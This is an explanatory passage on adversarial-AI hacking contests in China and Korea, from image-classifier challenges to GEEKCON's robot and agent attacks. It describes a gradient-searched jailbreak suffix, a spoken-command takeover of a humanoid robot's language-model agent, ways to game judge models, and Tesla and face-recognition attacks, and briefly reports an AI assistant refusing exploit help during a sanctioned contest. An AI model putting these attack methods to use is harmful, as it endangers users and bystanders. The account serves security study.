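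Adaptive Auto Attack reduced computation much less on defences such as Interpolation and Regularization, whose robustness their designers had greatly overestimated. This is a drawback, because a test is most valuable when a defence is weaker than it seems. AutoAttack includes one attack that does not use gradients, to guard against defences that hide them. Adaptive Auto Attack relies on gradients throughout, so a defence that hid them completely might wrongly appear robust.

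### Any change that people will accept

The other 2021 contest had no perturbation limit. Entrants could alter an ImageNet photograph in any way that fooled the classifier but left the subject recognisable to people. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) argued in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* that real attackers do not restrict themselves to invisible changes. The target classifiers were hidden, so attacks had to transfer from other models. The three targets were ordinary high-performing classifiers, with some padding and blurring of the picture as a mild defence, and the organisers replaced all three after the first stage.

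Without a limit, the organisers needed another way to discourage entrants from ruining the pictures. For the first two stages they used a formula:

score = 100 × A × √(1 − min(FID, 200)/200) × √(1 − 2(d − 0.2))

A is the share of pictures that fooled the classifiers. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the altered pictures as a group with the originals, and is higher when the altered ones look less natural. The number d is LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares each picture with its original using a neural network's internal features. The organisers raised values of d below 0.2 to 0.2 and lowered those above 0.7 to 0.7. An attack that fooled the classifiers every time, with an FID of 50 and a d of 0.3, would score about 77.

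According to Tianchi's contest page, *CVPR-2021 AIC-VI*, each team could make five submissions a day, and the leaderboard would be updated every hour. Teams could therefore learn from their scores, as in a black-box attack with a limited number of queries. The second stage lasted seven days, so a team had at most about 35 attempts against the new classifiers.

In the final, five human markers voted on whether each successful picture's meaning had changed and gave the picture a quality mark of up to five. A picture scored zero if the majority thought its meaning had changed, and otherwise scored its average mark divided by five. There were 5,000 pictures, so the maximum score was 5,000. AdvRandom, a team from Peking University and the University of Waterloo, won with 2,210, and GoodAdv came second with 2,114.

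AdvRandom's attack combined momentum, smoothing and random resizing, all of which CAAD entrants had used, and added a way to choose how much to alter each picture. The program tried limits of 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 32 and 64 in turn, using eight classifiers to make the altered picture and others to check it. It stopped once the checking classifiers gave the right label a probability below 1%, so it altered each picture only as much as seemed necessary. CAAD had not rewarded smaller changes.

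GoodAdv apparently came close to winning because it fooled the classifiers more often than AdvRandom, though with pictures of lower quality. Chen and colleagues instead attributed its second place to the visual quality of its pictures. AdvRandom calculated that its successful pictures averaged 2.85 for quality, compared with 2.3 for the next best team. If GoodAdv averaged 2.3 or less, it must have fooled the classifiers with at least 92% of its pictures to reach its score, compared with about 78% for AdvRandom, judging by AdvRandom's figures.

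Two of GoodAdv's members, Xiao Yang and Wenzhao Xiang, also appear to have helped organise the white-box contest, judging by its report's author list. Chen and colleagues did not discuss the overlap. The markers' votes limited what an insider could gain, but knowing the target classifiers in advance would have helped.

The organisers, Chen and colleagues, reported 3,007 submissions from around 100 teams, while the winners' paper, *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022), gives 1,559 teams. The figure of 1,559 is probably the number of registrations.

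### Faces, forgeries and state backing

Other Chinese contests on images and faces are less well documented. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences ran the DeepFake Game Competition, in which some teams made face-swapped images and others wrote programs to detect them. *DFGC 2021* (2021) covers the first edition, which ran on the competition site CodaLab, and *DFGC 2022* (Peng, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) covers the second. Like CAAD, the contest set attackers against defenders, but its attackers made forgeries that should also deceive people.

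The clearest case of state backing is the Artificial Intelligence Security Competition of 2022. *Artificial Intelligence Security Competition (AISC)* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists the organisers as Zhongguancun Laboratory, the China Industrial Control Systems Cyber Emergency Response Team, Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the company RealAI. The competition had tracks on deepfakes, autonomous driving and face recognition. Fairly few contestants took part. Three names from DemiguiseWoo, which came third in Alibaba's unrestricted contest, also appear in the report's author list.

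Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay, co-hosted the Global AI Defense Challenge series. The organisers' release, PR Newswire's *The Global AI Defense Challenge 2024 Launched with Over $75,000 in Prizes* (2024), lists one track on protecting programs that generate pictures from text and another on detecting doctored financial certificates, an immediate problem for a payment company. The following year's release, Business Wire's *The Global AI Defense Challenge 2025 Launched to Fight Bad AI* (2025), announced tracks on images, video and audio.

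By 2026, students could compete on a wider range of attacks. The contest guide, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *2026 第二届大学生人工智能安全竞赛* (2026), lists data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data; backdoors, which make a model misbehave when an input contains a secret trigger; and model inversion, which recovers information about the training data from the model. The organisers set these tasks in simulated industries such as finance, electricity and medicine.

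### Leaderboard and stage

| | GeekPwn's stage contests | White-box contest, 2021 | Unrestricted contest, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Some products and services, some research models | 30 research defences | Six research classifiers |
| Access | Usually black-box | White-box, with a computing budget | Black-box, with scores as feedback |
| Score | Success on a few pictures | Average over 150,000 results in the final | Formula, then human markers |
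| Audience | People in the hall, and the press | Entrants and researchers | Entrants and researchers |
| Released afterwards | Mostly placings | Benchmark with the top five attacks; winner's code | Descriptions of the top five methods |

The leaderboard contests produced most of the results that other researchers could reuse. After the white-box contest, the organisers set up a public benchmark that included the contest's top five attacks and let anyone upload a new attack or defence. Liu and colleagues released their program. The pictures came from public collections, so another group could run the same test and compare results. CAAD's online contest had allowed this only in part, because its final pictures were secret.

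Nobody could build on IYSWIM's attack on Amazon's Rekognition in the same way, because GeekPwn published too little about it and Amazon could alter the service at any time. A stage contest can still show whether an attack works on something people use, which Alibaba's 2021 contests did not test. The 30 defences were research models, so a high score against them gives no direct evidence about Alibaba's own content filters.

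The formats also attracted different kinds of attention. GeekPwn claimed that thousands of hackers attended its 2018 final in Shanghai, and a presenter mistaken for Arnold Schwarzenegger made an easy news story. The winner's 0.143-point lead over the runner-up in the white-box contest was harder to turn into a news story, but it mattered to researchers and recruiters. Alibaba offered the top 20 teams in the unrestricted contest a fast track through its campus recruitment.

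## Contests on language models, robots and automated hackers

In GeekPwn's early AI contests, the goal was to make a program give a wrong answer, such as mislabelling a photograph. After the contest became GEEKCON in 2023, its AI challenges shifted to machines that act on a model's output. In 2025 two researchers took over a humanoid robot by speaking to it. In 2026 the organisers added a challenge for AI hackers, and the event's theme was whether it would be the last contest for human hackers.

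### DARKNAVY and KEEN

The contest's 2025 website, which includes GEEKCON's *Honor Roll*, credits the event to DARKNAVY, a security research company, and describes GEEKCON as the new version of GeekPwn. The clearest link to KEEN is its founder, Wang Qi. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *黑客大赛被某头部无人机厂商报警*, names him as chairman of GEEKCON's organising committee in October 2026. GEEKCON's descriptions of DARKNAVY and the event do not mention KEEN, so it is unclear whether DARKNAVY grew out of KEEN or took over the contest from it.

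The main contest, called DAF, sets a time limit but leaves the targets and methods open. The site lists Redbud, a student team from Tsinghua University, as the 2024 winner but doesn't describe what the team attacked. Most of the 2025 prizes went to the kind of work GeekPwn had always rewarded. Contestants made cryptocurrency wallets send money, filmed secretly through other people's smart glasses, and tracked and "stole" a smart motorcycle. AI featured in another Shanghai contest that year, on drones and robots.

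DARKNAVY employed several of the 2025 prizewinners, including the two who attacked the robot. Under GEEKCON's rules an award recognises the individual and not the employer, but the conflict of interest remains. A program scored CAAD's online contest by counting correct labels, whereas GEEKCON's committee gives awards based on its own judgement of research effort, technical breakthrough and innovation.

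### A robot that takes spoken orders

According to Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025), the two researchers, Shipei Qu and Zikai Xu, used only a spoken command to take control of a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, then used it to infect other robots. The robot cost about 100,000 yuan ($14,200). They exploited a flaw in its built-in agent, a program that uses a large language model to decide what to do next.

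A robot of this kind generally turns speech into text, passes the text to the language model, and runs whatever action the model selects. The danger depends on which actions the surrounding software allows. If the model can only choose from a short list of gestures, a hostile sentence can make the robot wave at the wrong time. The speaker may gain control of the whole computer if the model can also issue commands to the robot's operating system.

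Unlike the Berkeley attack on DeepSpeech, which needed the recogniser to produce a wrong transcript, this attack could work with an accurate one, because the words themselves caused the harm. The attacker did not need to hide a command inside another recording.

The attack took more work than the phrase "a single voice command" suggests. GEEKCON's description mentions several unknown vulnerabilities, and voice was only one way to gain access. OODA Loop's trade-press brief, *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*, also mentions wireless links and four-legged robots. Qu's summary of *Skynet Starter Kit*, a later talk at the German hacker conference Chaos Communication Congress, lists weaknesses in the robots' radios, cloud services and on-device agents.

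heise online's *39C3*, a report on that talk, adds that the researchers needed two weeks of intensive work to take apart a virtual machine and alter the robot's built-in software. The virtual machine was probably a layer that hid Unitree's code from competitors. Once past it, they unlocked restricted functions and added dangerous movements. On a code word, the robot punched a test dummy.

Qu also demonstrated a takeover for a journalist. Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* describes how, after about a minute, the light on the robot's head turned from blue to red and the robot stopped responding to its controller. It then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. Qu's colleague Xiao said that in such a hack, the attacker first takes control remotely, then bypasses the official controller and drives the motors directly. The second stage probably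 matters more for safety, since any limits the manufacturer built into its controller would no longer apply.

The infected robots were offline, according to Fanatical Futurist's headline. Disconnecting a robot from the internet keeps out distant attackers but may not keep out another robot within radio range.

GEEKCON's rules forbid the committee and contestants from giving details of the flaws to third parties before the manufacturer has fixed them. How quickly that happens depends on the manufacturer. The DARKNAVY researchers said that Unitree only began building a dedicated security team in 2025, so there may have been few people there to act on a report.

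### Searching for flaws in agents

Fengyu Liu, a doctoral student at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave a talk at GEEKCON in 2025 on automatically finding taint-style vulnerabilities in agents. In these flaws, text from an outsider reaches a sensitive operation, such as running code or searching a database, without a proper check. An ordinary web program usually passes the text along nearly unchanged, but in an agent the language model interprets it and writes something new, so a tester can't just send a hostile string and see whether it reaches the operation.

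Liu used directed fuzzing, which generates large numbers of inputs and steers them towards a chosen place in the program. His inputs were prompts, the instructions a user gives to a language model. The flaws he looked for are easier to repair than the one in the panda example, because a programmer can put a check in front of the sensitive operation. The check works however the attacker words the prompt, provided it does not rely on the model's judgement.

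The programme for 24 October 2026 included a session called "From Prompt to Torque". Torque is the turning force of a motor, so the session probably covered how instructions reach a robot's joints, a route Qu and Xu had exploited the year before. The technology news site IT之家 (2026) gave only this session's title but described two others in detail.

In one attack, an anonymous contestant used a previously unknown flaw in a bank's app. After the victim's phone opened a link, money the victim sent to friends or relatives went to the contestant instead, and the contestant could change the amount. In the other, an anonymous contestant took over a drone. Both attacks were on ordinary software, so AI was still only one of GEEKCON's targets in 2026.

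### How much may an attacker change?

CAAD let attackers change each pixel value by at most 32, a limit that a program can check in a fraction of a second and that roughly matches what people notice. Text has no agreed equivalent. The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much an attacker has altered a request, because adding "do not" to "open the door" reverses its meaning, while translating it changes every word but keeps the meaning.

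Someone trying to make an assistant answer a forbidden question often has no original to stay close to and can write anything, including a long story in which a character needs the answer. By contrast, an image attacker who starts with a picture of a panda has to end with one that still looks like a panda.

Researchers have still carried over the gradient attack. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues added a string of 20 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, to a request the model would normally refuse. They searched for the string s that minimised

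L(s) = −log p(t | q + s)

Here q is the request, t is the opening of a cooperative answer, such as "Sure, here is", and p is the probability that the model gives to that opening. Tokens can't be changed in small steps, whereas a pixel value can move by one step out of 255. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are also about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of that length, too many to try them all. The program therefore used the gradient only to shortlist promising swaps, tried several hundred of them, and kept the best.

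The researchers chose the limit of 20 tokens, and it did not reflect what a reader would overlook, since the strings looked like gibberish and anyone could have spotted them. A contest could instead limit the length of the prompt, the number of messages or attempts, or the places where an attacker may put text. For an agent that reads web pages, the limit on places matters most, because an attacker who controls one page is in a much weaker position than one who can type instructions directly.

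### Deciding whether the attack worked

A language model's paragraph-long answer is harder to score than an image classifier's single label. The model may refuse, agree but write nothing useful, or refuse at first and then answer. Zou and colleagues mainly checked whether the reply contained stock refusal phrases, which is quick but counts a useless answer as a successful attack.

Many researchers now use a second language model to judge the answers. Its false positives matter more when successful attacks are rarer. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and the judge recognises all of them but also passes 5% of the failures. It will report 69 successes, 49 of them false. In a contest, teams would soon learn to write prompts that exploit the judge's mistakes. Human markers, as used in Alibaba's unrestricted image contest, avoid some of these problems, but they are slow and may disagree about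 how harmful an answer is.

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail nine times and work the tenth. The organisers therefore have to decide how many attempts each prompt gets and whether one success is enough. This was less of a problem at CAAD, where the defences mostly produced the same label every time they were given the same file.

Attacks on agents are easier to score because agents take actions a referee can check, such as moving a robot, changing a bank balance or deleting a file. An attacker who gets an agent to promise something it cannot do has achieved nothing. This makes the robot challenge a better fit for a stage than a contest to extract forbidden text, which the organisers could hardly show to an audience.

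Leaderboard contests have begun to cover agents as well. In 2026, IJCAI, the conference that had hosted Alibaba's contest on product photographs, listed an OpenClaw Security Attack-and-Defense Challenge. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that carries out tasks on its user's computer. The organisers opened registration on 22 April, started test phases on 10 May and 1 June, and asked for solutions and papers by 12 June. Like CAAD, the contest covered both attack and defence and was open to researchers from any country.

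### AI as a contestant

GEEKCON's programme for October 2026 included an "AI hacker extreme challenge" and an "AI hacker debate". IT之家 listed both without a format, entrants or a result, so the listing provides little evidence of how well AI systems hack. Codegate, a hacking contest in Seoul, had published a placing three months earlier.

The Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology and the forum that runs Codegate jointly built an "AI hacker" and entered it in the final. 정 (2026) explained in *국제해킹방어대회 '코드게이트', 23일 코엑스서 개최* that it would work on the same problems as the human teams. In the open division, contestants had 24 hours to solve tasks. Each solved task yielded a hidden "flag" as proof, so no one had to judge the quality of an answer.

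유 (2026) reported in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* that the AI hacker came 18th in the open division. The event had 3,333 participants from 88 countries, but only a select few remained for the final (The Korea Times, 2026), so 18th may have been close to the bottom. 유 also reported an assessment that AI still could not match people's strategy and judgement on complicated problems.

The human teams also appear to have used AI, however. According to a subheading in 유's article, combining several AI models was decisive in winning. BunkyoWesterns, the Japanese team that won the open division and 50 million won ($36,000), may therefore owe part of its success to the same technology as the entrant it beat. The result compares an AI system working alone with people who probably had AI tools, so it is little evidence of how the system would do against people without them.

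Other organisers in 2026 chose different rules:

| Contest | Rule on AI |
|---|---|
| Codegate, Seoul | An AI entrant competed on the same tasks as human teams |
| LakeCTF, Switzerland | The organisers banned language models from the final |
| Imperial College London's agent contest | Only autonomous agents competed, and human help cost points |
| TISC finals, Singapore | Some tasks kept contestants away from their own computers |

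EPFL (2026) reported that ten teams reached the final of LakeCTF, which the Swiss university's hacking team helps to run. Imperial College London's *Hackathon agenda* describes a contest in which teams built their agents beforehand and the agents kept running through the lunch break.

The source for the Singapore rule is a contestant's account, *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals* (2026). One task was to break into a physical Windows kiosk, with seven minutes per attempt and no personal devices. The writer, who came tenth, also reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant, started refusing requests for help with exploits during the contest. A contestant who relies on a commercial model can therefore lose that help partway through, for reasons unrelated to skill.

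### "The last human hacker contest?"

Wang Qi said that GEEKCON 2026 nearly didn't happen because AI had advanced so fast that year that it had almost replaced human hackers. He asked why he should encourage young people to choose a career with no future if AI was bound to replace 99% of white hats (hackers who find flaws so that companies can fix them). He had thought of holding one last event as a farewell, and said the theme, "The last human hacker contest?", had originally ended in a full stop. He said a reason to continue was to find "this young person", apparently the one AI would not replace, who might already be in the hall.

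The 99% figure came from a rhetorical question, not a measurement. Results measured in 2026 support a weaker claim. In May, The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) described a contest in which AI systems helped both attackers and defenders but made mistakes and could not match experienced professionals or even the best computer science students. In July, Codegate's AI entrant finished well behind the winners.

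Both results were months old when Wang spoke, and AI companies had since released stronger models. An entrant built in October might have finished much higher, so neither result refutes him. But they show that as late as July, a purpose-built system working alone was not winning a strong contest.

Contests like Codegate also test only part of what GEEKCON's contestants do. In those contests, the organisers plant each flaw, know that a solution exists, and expect teams to find it within a day. A GEEKCON contestant has to find an unknown flaw in a finished product, sometimes after weeks of work with the device, and then make the attack work on stage. AI may be weaker at handling hardware and deciding which products are worth the effort, and much stronger at reading large amounts of code. A fair test of Wang's remark would give people without AI, people with AI and AI alone the same unfamiliar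 devices and the same number of weeks.

The 2026 programme is weak evidence for or against the "almost replaced" claim. People demonstrated the bank and drone attacks, but nobody has reported how much AI helped to find the flaws. The claim could be true even of a contest with only human contestants, if AI did most of the research.

### The drone complaint

A technology blogger reported that a drone manufacturer called the police during GeekCon, claiming that the event involved illegal hacking lessons and incitement to hack (arthur, 2026, *GeekCon 無人機破解賽傳遭廠商報警 選手裁判遭帶走調查*). According to the blogger, the organisers suspended the drone session and police took away several contestants and referees to assist the investigation. The police had made no public statement by 27 October, and nobody had confirmed which company complained. The rest of the event closed as planned.

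The organisers supplied a popular consumer drone. A referee sent it false GPS signals so that it registered the stage as a no-fly zone and locked itself. The contestant then had to take full control of the drone through an unknown flaw and make it take off. According to IT之家's summary of GEEKCON's own announcement, which does not mention the police, the contestant succeeded.

China had begun to prosecute people for removing this kind of restriction. Global Times' *China cracks down on illegal drone hacking* (2026) reported that the Ministry of Public Security had published ten cases. In one, a man in Shanghai had sold unlocking software since 2022 and modified more than 100 drones. The ministry said such work could amount to illegally controlling computer systems or supplying tools to do so. GEEKCON's contestant also got past a no-fly restriction, but on a drone provided for the purpose,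 and nobody has suggested that the contestant sold the method. Tan Xiaosheng, a former chief security officer of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, said the contest never reveals the details of a flaw or the manufacturer's name.

The session's legality may depend on whether the manufacturer had given permission, and arthur pointed out that this was not known. The contest's sponsors included Huawei and the security divisions of Tencent and Xiaomi, so some large companies evidently saw a benefit in it. The same legal question would arise for a robot, since the attacker takes over a device whose maker may never have agreed to the test. CAAD's entrants did not run this risk, because they attacked classifiers that other teams had submitted for that purpose.

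## What passed from the contests into research groups and company laboratories

Wang Qi wanted GeekPwn to connect hackers with people in other technical fields, KEEN reported after the Las Vegas event of August 2018. If that worked, security researchers should have learned at the contests how to attack AI. There are a few signs that some did, but in most of the known cases, machine-learning groups brought methods they had already published, and company laboratories presented work they had begun elsewhere.

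### Who reached the finals

The table sorts the finalists and prizewinners of 2018 and 2019 by where their members worked or studied.

| Field | Team | Home | Stage contests | Online contest, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | TSAIL | Tsinghua University | 1st in Las Vegas, 3rd in Shanghai 2018, 1st in Shanghai 2019 | 2nd in defence and targeted attack, 3rd in non-targeted attack |
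| Machine learning | IYSWIM; FAIR & JHU | Johns Hopkins University and Facebook AI Research | 1st in Shanghai 2018 | 1st in defence |
| Machine learning | ysharma1126 | Borealis AI, UCLA and industry | – | 1st in both attacks, 3rd in defence |
| Machine learning | RNG | USTC | Special mention, Shanghai 2018 | 5th in targeted attack |
| Machine learning | Labmem2018 | Probably USTC | – | 2nd in non-targeted attack |
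| Machine learning | dlight | SenseTime and the Chinese University of Hong Kong | – | 4th in defence |
| Security | NorthwestSec | Independent researchers | 2nd in Las Vegas | 3rd in targeted attack, 4th in non-targeted attack |
| Security | Blade | Tencent | Unplaced in Las Vegas, special mention in Shanghai 2018 | – |
| Probably security | JD-Omega | The online retailer JD.com | Unplaced in Las Vegas | – |
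| Probably security | NISLer | Probably NISL, a Tsinghua security laboratory | Hid a person from a camera, Shanghai 2019 | – |
| Unclear | YYZZ | Students or graduates, probably of Yale or Cornell | 3rd in Las Vegas | – |
| Unclear | UCNESL | Students or graduates | Unplaced in Las Vegas | – |
| Unclear | OWLET | Probably Shanbay, a language-learning company | 2nd in Shanghai 2018 | – |
| Unclear | USTC-ALIBABA | USTC and Alibaba | Special mention, Shanghai 2018 | – |
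| Unclear | Hiding Cat | Not reported | Hid a person from a camera, Shanghai 2019 | – |

Some of these affiliations are guesses. OWLET is matched to Shanbay by elimination, since GeekPwn listed the organisations behind the Shanghai finalists and Shanbay is the only one that fits no other team. The USTC label is also loose, because the group's senior members, Zhang and Yu, published on hiding data in images, a branch of security. Teaflow and Kunlin, which won smaller online prizes, are missing because GeekPwn did not describe their members.

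Machine-learning teams won all six first places: three online, one in Las Vegas, one in Shanghai in 2018, and one in the 2019 image contest. The best result by a security team was NorthwestSec's second place in Las Vegas. NorthwestSec also won $7,000 of the $99,000 in online track prizes.

The simplest explanation is that CAAD tested a machine-learning skill. Entrants had to calculate gradients through several large networks and get the resulting attack to work on another one. Experience finding logic errors in door locks is little help with that. The results therefore don't show that hackers are bad at attacking AI products, which usually have locks, apps and databases around the model.

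The winners' earlier work suggests that they brought their methods to GeekPwn rather than learning them from hackers. TSAIL had already won at NIPS 2017 with the momentum method it used in Las Vegas, and Cihang Xie had published his random-resizing defence before he won in Shanghai.

NorthwestSec is the best evidence that a security team learned from the contests. It worked from earlier entrants' public code and finished ahead of four other teams on stage. The team argued in its technical report that competition is an effective way to speed up learning about security, according to *[读论文]CAAD-2018 Targeted Attack方向季军技术报告*, a summary on a Chinese programmers' website. As a prizewinner, the team is not a neutral source, but its progress supports the claim, and the blogger who summarised the report passed the methods on to Chinese readers. NorthwestSec may not have been a Chinese team, however,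 since GeekPwn did not report where its members worked.

### What the contestants did next

In April 2019, eight months after TSAIL's win in Las Vegas, *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019) showed how to fool a face recogniser that outputs only "same person" or "different person". Three of the seven authors worked at Tencent AI Lab, which is separate from Keen Lab and Tencent's other security teams. The lead author, Yinpeng Dong, had competed for TSAIL and did most of this work as an intern at Tencent AI Lab.

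CAAD's attackers made an image on their own models and submitted it once. The face attack needs no model of its own, but it sends the target thousands of queries. Suppose an attacker wants the system to accept a photograph x of himself as somebody else. He starts with a picture x* that the system already accepts, namely a photograph of the victim, and moves it gradually towards his own:

x_new = x* + z + μ(x − x*)

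Here z is a small random change, and μ sets how far each step moves the picture towards the attacker's photograph. The program keeps x_new only if the system still accepts it and it is closer to x. After enough steps, the picture looks like the attacker, but the system still identifies it as the victim.

The pull towards x is essential because a face picture of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values, and in a space that large a purely random step almost never leads closer to the goal. The program also multiplies μ by exp(p − 1/5), where p is its recent success rate, so μ grows by about 35% if half of the recent steps succeeded and shrinks by about 18% if none did.

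Two more techniques reduce the number of queries needed. The program searches for changes in a smaller picture, 45 by 45 pixels, and enlarges them. It also alters only a twentieth of the values at each step, favouring values whose changes helped before. After 5,000 queries, the remaining difference from the original photograph was about 30 times smaller than with the next best method.

The researchers then attacked Tencent's face-verification service for outside developers. They used ten pairs of faces, allowed 10,000 queries per pair, and counted a similarity score above 90 as a match. Their average squared error was 0.00254 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a typical change of about 13 on the usual 0-to-255 scale. The two rival methods needed changes of about 33. The same attack needed changes of only 1 to 2 against three research models, so the commercial service was much harder to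 fool, although ten pairs is a small sample.

The contests and the paper involved some of the same people. Dong competed for TSAIL and wrote the paper with Zhu Jun, but its acknowledgements credit the Tencent internship and research grants. The technique also required querying the defence, which CAAD's rules did not allow. If anything, the research came before the contest, because GeekPwn's face-recognition round took place six months later.

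Dong finished his doctorate under Zhu in 2022 and became an assistant professor at Tsinghua's College of AI in February 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Yinpeng DONG*, which lists large-model safety and alignment among his subjects. He was already working on adversarial examples as a doctoral student when he entered CAAD, so the contest probably confirmed a direction he had chosen.

When Xie presented his feature-denoising networks to VALSE, a Chinese computer-vision seminar, in September 2019, the announcement of his talk cited his CAAD score alongside his own laboratory tests. Researchers usually choose the attacks they test their defences on, but Xie had not chosen the attacks used in CAAD, which made the score more convincing. In this case the contest did influence research, though the work belonged to an American university and an American company.

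Contestants who came to GeekPwn as hackers seem mostly to have stayed in ordinary security, judging by speaker biographies from the security conference HITB. Hetian Shi of Tsinghua's NISL, a GeekPwn winner, works on hardware and connected devices. Yue Liu, who broke into targets at GeekPwn every year from 2020 to 2022, leads a team at the security company QI-ANXIN, and two of his colleagues there specialise in virtualisation, the software that runs one computer inside another. These are only a few people invited to speak at a hacking conference, so others may have moved to AI without appearing there.

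### A company from TSAIL

Jianfei Chen, who had been a doctoral student under Zhu in TSAIL, writes on his personal page, *About*, that he co-founded RealAI in 2018. China Daily (2021) reported that Tsinghua incubated and backed the company, and that its RealSafe product offered attacks and defences for AI models, including a check for backdoors. The newspaper compared RealSafe to antivirus software and a firewall.

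RealAI and the contest teams came from the same group, but Chen was not one of the four TSAIL members GeekPwn named in 2018. RealAI was founded in the same year as CAAD, which doesn't show that the contest led to the company. NIPS 2017 is at least as likely to have inspired it, and so is the fact that companies were beginning to buy face recognition.

The company's best-known demonstration resembled those at GeekPwn. Kang (2021), in *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless*, described how RealAI obtained a photograph of the phone's owner, calculated a pattern for the area around the eyes, printed it and stuck it to a pair of glasses frames. A tester wearing the glasses unlocked 19 Android phones and got into a dozen apps. The attack failed on only one of the 20 phones, an iPhone 11, probably because that phone uses infrared light to measure the depth of a face,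 which a flat printed pattern doesn't reproduce.

The idea behind RealAI's glasses predates GeekPwn's 2017 suggestion of unlocking a phone with any face as a contest entry. Mahmood Sharif and colleagues had published an attack with printed glasses frames in 2016. Dong and colleagues cited it in their face-recognition paper and noted that the attack needed full access to the model. RealAI made the idea work on phones that people could buy.

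### Company laboratories at the Las Vegas event

KEEN's side event at DEF CON had ten talks, and about half of the speakers came from security teams or company laboratories. Bo Shi of Yunding Lab, Tencent's cloud-security laboratory, spoke about using generative adversarial networks on malicious software. One network alters a malicious program until the antivirus model classifies it as harmless, and the model then trains on the altered versions. The altered program still has to run, so the attacker cannot change it as freely as they could change a photograph.

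Weilin Xu, the Baidu X-Lab intern who spoke about self-driving cars, was also a doctoral student at the University of Virginia. His talk connected an American university, a Chinese company and a Chinese contest, so his knowledge should not be credited to any one of them alone.

KEEN's account shows that both laboratories were working on AI attacks by August 2018 and considered GeekPwn a good place to discuss them. It doesn't show that either began this work because of the contest. Yunding Lab's later collaboration with GeekPwn, in 2019 and 2020, concerned cloud computing. There is slightly more evidence that Blade Team learned from the contests, since it entered both CAAD stage contests of 2018 and went from no placing in the first to a special mention in the second, but this is weak evidence of improvement.

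### Keen Lab and the Tesla

The best-known Chinese attack on an AI product in these years came from Tencent Keen Security Lab, whose members had once competed for KEEN. The lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes three attacks on a Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

One was conventional hacking. The researchers broke into the Autopilot computer and inserted code into the program that sends steering commands. Each command carries a counter and a timestamp to prevent forgery, so they let the genuine program fill these in and changed only the steering angle. They could then steer the car with a wireless gamepad. The attack worked without limits when the car was parked or using cruise control at high speed. Shortly after a change from reverse to forward gear, it worked up to about 8 kilometres an hour.

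The other two attacks targeted the car's vision system. Tesla controlled the windscreen wipers with a neural network that scored the camera image for rain from 0 to 1. The researchers could feed their own images to this network and read its score, but they could not calculate its gradient. Each test took at least a second on the car, which was too slow for the published black-box attacks they tried. One of those attacks was by Yash Sharma, who later led the team ysharma1126, and his colleagues.

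They used particle swarm optimisation instead, which keeps a group of candidate noise patterns, in this case 50. In its usual form, each pattern x moves at a velocity v:

v ← w·v + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x), then x ← x + v

Here p is the best version that this pattern has reached, g is the best that any pattern has reached, r₁ and r₂ are random numbers, and w, c₁ and c₂ are constants. Each pattern moves towards its own best result and the group's. A round of 50 tests would take nearly a minute, but the method needs no gradient. It raised the rain score of one picture from 0.0113 to 0.8204 with a change that people could hardly see.

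That attack altered the image inside the computer. To make it physical, the researchers put a television in front of the car and searched directly for a picture that raised the score. Fine black-and-white speckle failed, probably because the camera could not resolve it. A texture resembling cells or water started the wipers on a dry windscreen.

Lane recognition gave a more worrying result. The researchers first tried to make a lane marking disappear. This worked only with patches that a driver would notice, and they concluded that the system was robust in ordinary conditions. They suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly hidden markings. A network that readily completes a broken line might also detect a false one, so they stuck a few small patches on the road at an intersection. With automatic steering on, the car followed them into the oncoming lane.

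The stickers exposed a fault in the car's steering as well as the model's mistake. According to the researchers, the car steered by the recognised lane alone and did not check whether that lane led into oncoming traffic. Once worked out, neither the sticker attack nor the television attack requires breaking into the car, but Keen Lab had to break in to study the networks. A hacking background probably helped most at that stage. CAAD's teams worked on models that anyone could download, and they would have struggled to get at one locked inside a car.

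Keen Lab's Tesla study cites international research on adversarial examples, including Goodfellow's panda image, but none of GeekPwn's contests. The lab's members had been at Tencent since 2016, before GeekPwn held an AI contest. The study is therefore linked to GeekPwn by a shared past, and the skills that clearly carried over were those used at Pwn2Own.

### The other likely teachers

The NIPS 2017 competition probably shaped this work more than CAAD did, because CAAD inherited its rules and public code from that competition. NIPS 2017 supports the idea that contests teach people to attack AI, but an American company's research group organized it, without any influence from hacking culture.

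Companies also had their own reasons to study adversarial examples. Tencent sold face verification to developers, and Alibaba had to catch banned goods in altered photographs. Both could hire people trained at Tsinghua or abroad, and they would probably have taken up the subject without GeekPwn. The contest gave Chinese security teams an early chance to try it, with a deadline and an audience.

The connection between contests and careers is much better documented for ordinary software. Lawfare describes a report on an integrated Chinese system for developing talent that includes hacking contests, bug bounties and universities. Nobody has shown that a comparable system for attacks on AI grew out of GeekPwn.

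### Whom to tell about a model's mistake

Kanxue's live reports on the 2019 event cover ten contests and demonstrations. Six of the reports, on targets such as Cisco routers, D-Link gateways and a Philips loudspeaker, end with a promise that the organisers will report the flaws and help the makers repair them. The two reports on adversarial examples contain no such promise.

One reason is that there was often no vendor to notify. Contestants hid from YOLOv3, a free research model that anyone could copy, and a better version from its designers would not have changed the products already built on the old one. Amazon was the obvious company to notify about the Amazon attack of 2018, but GeekPwn's release on the attack does not mention a report to the company.

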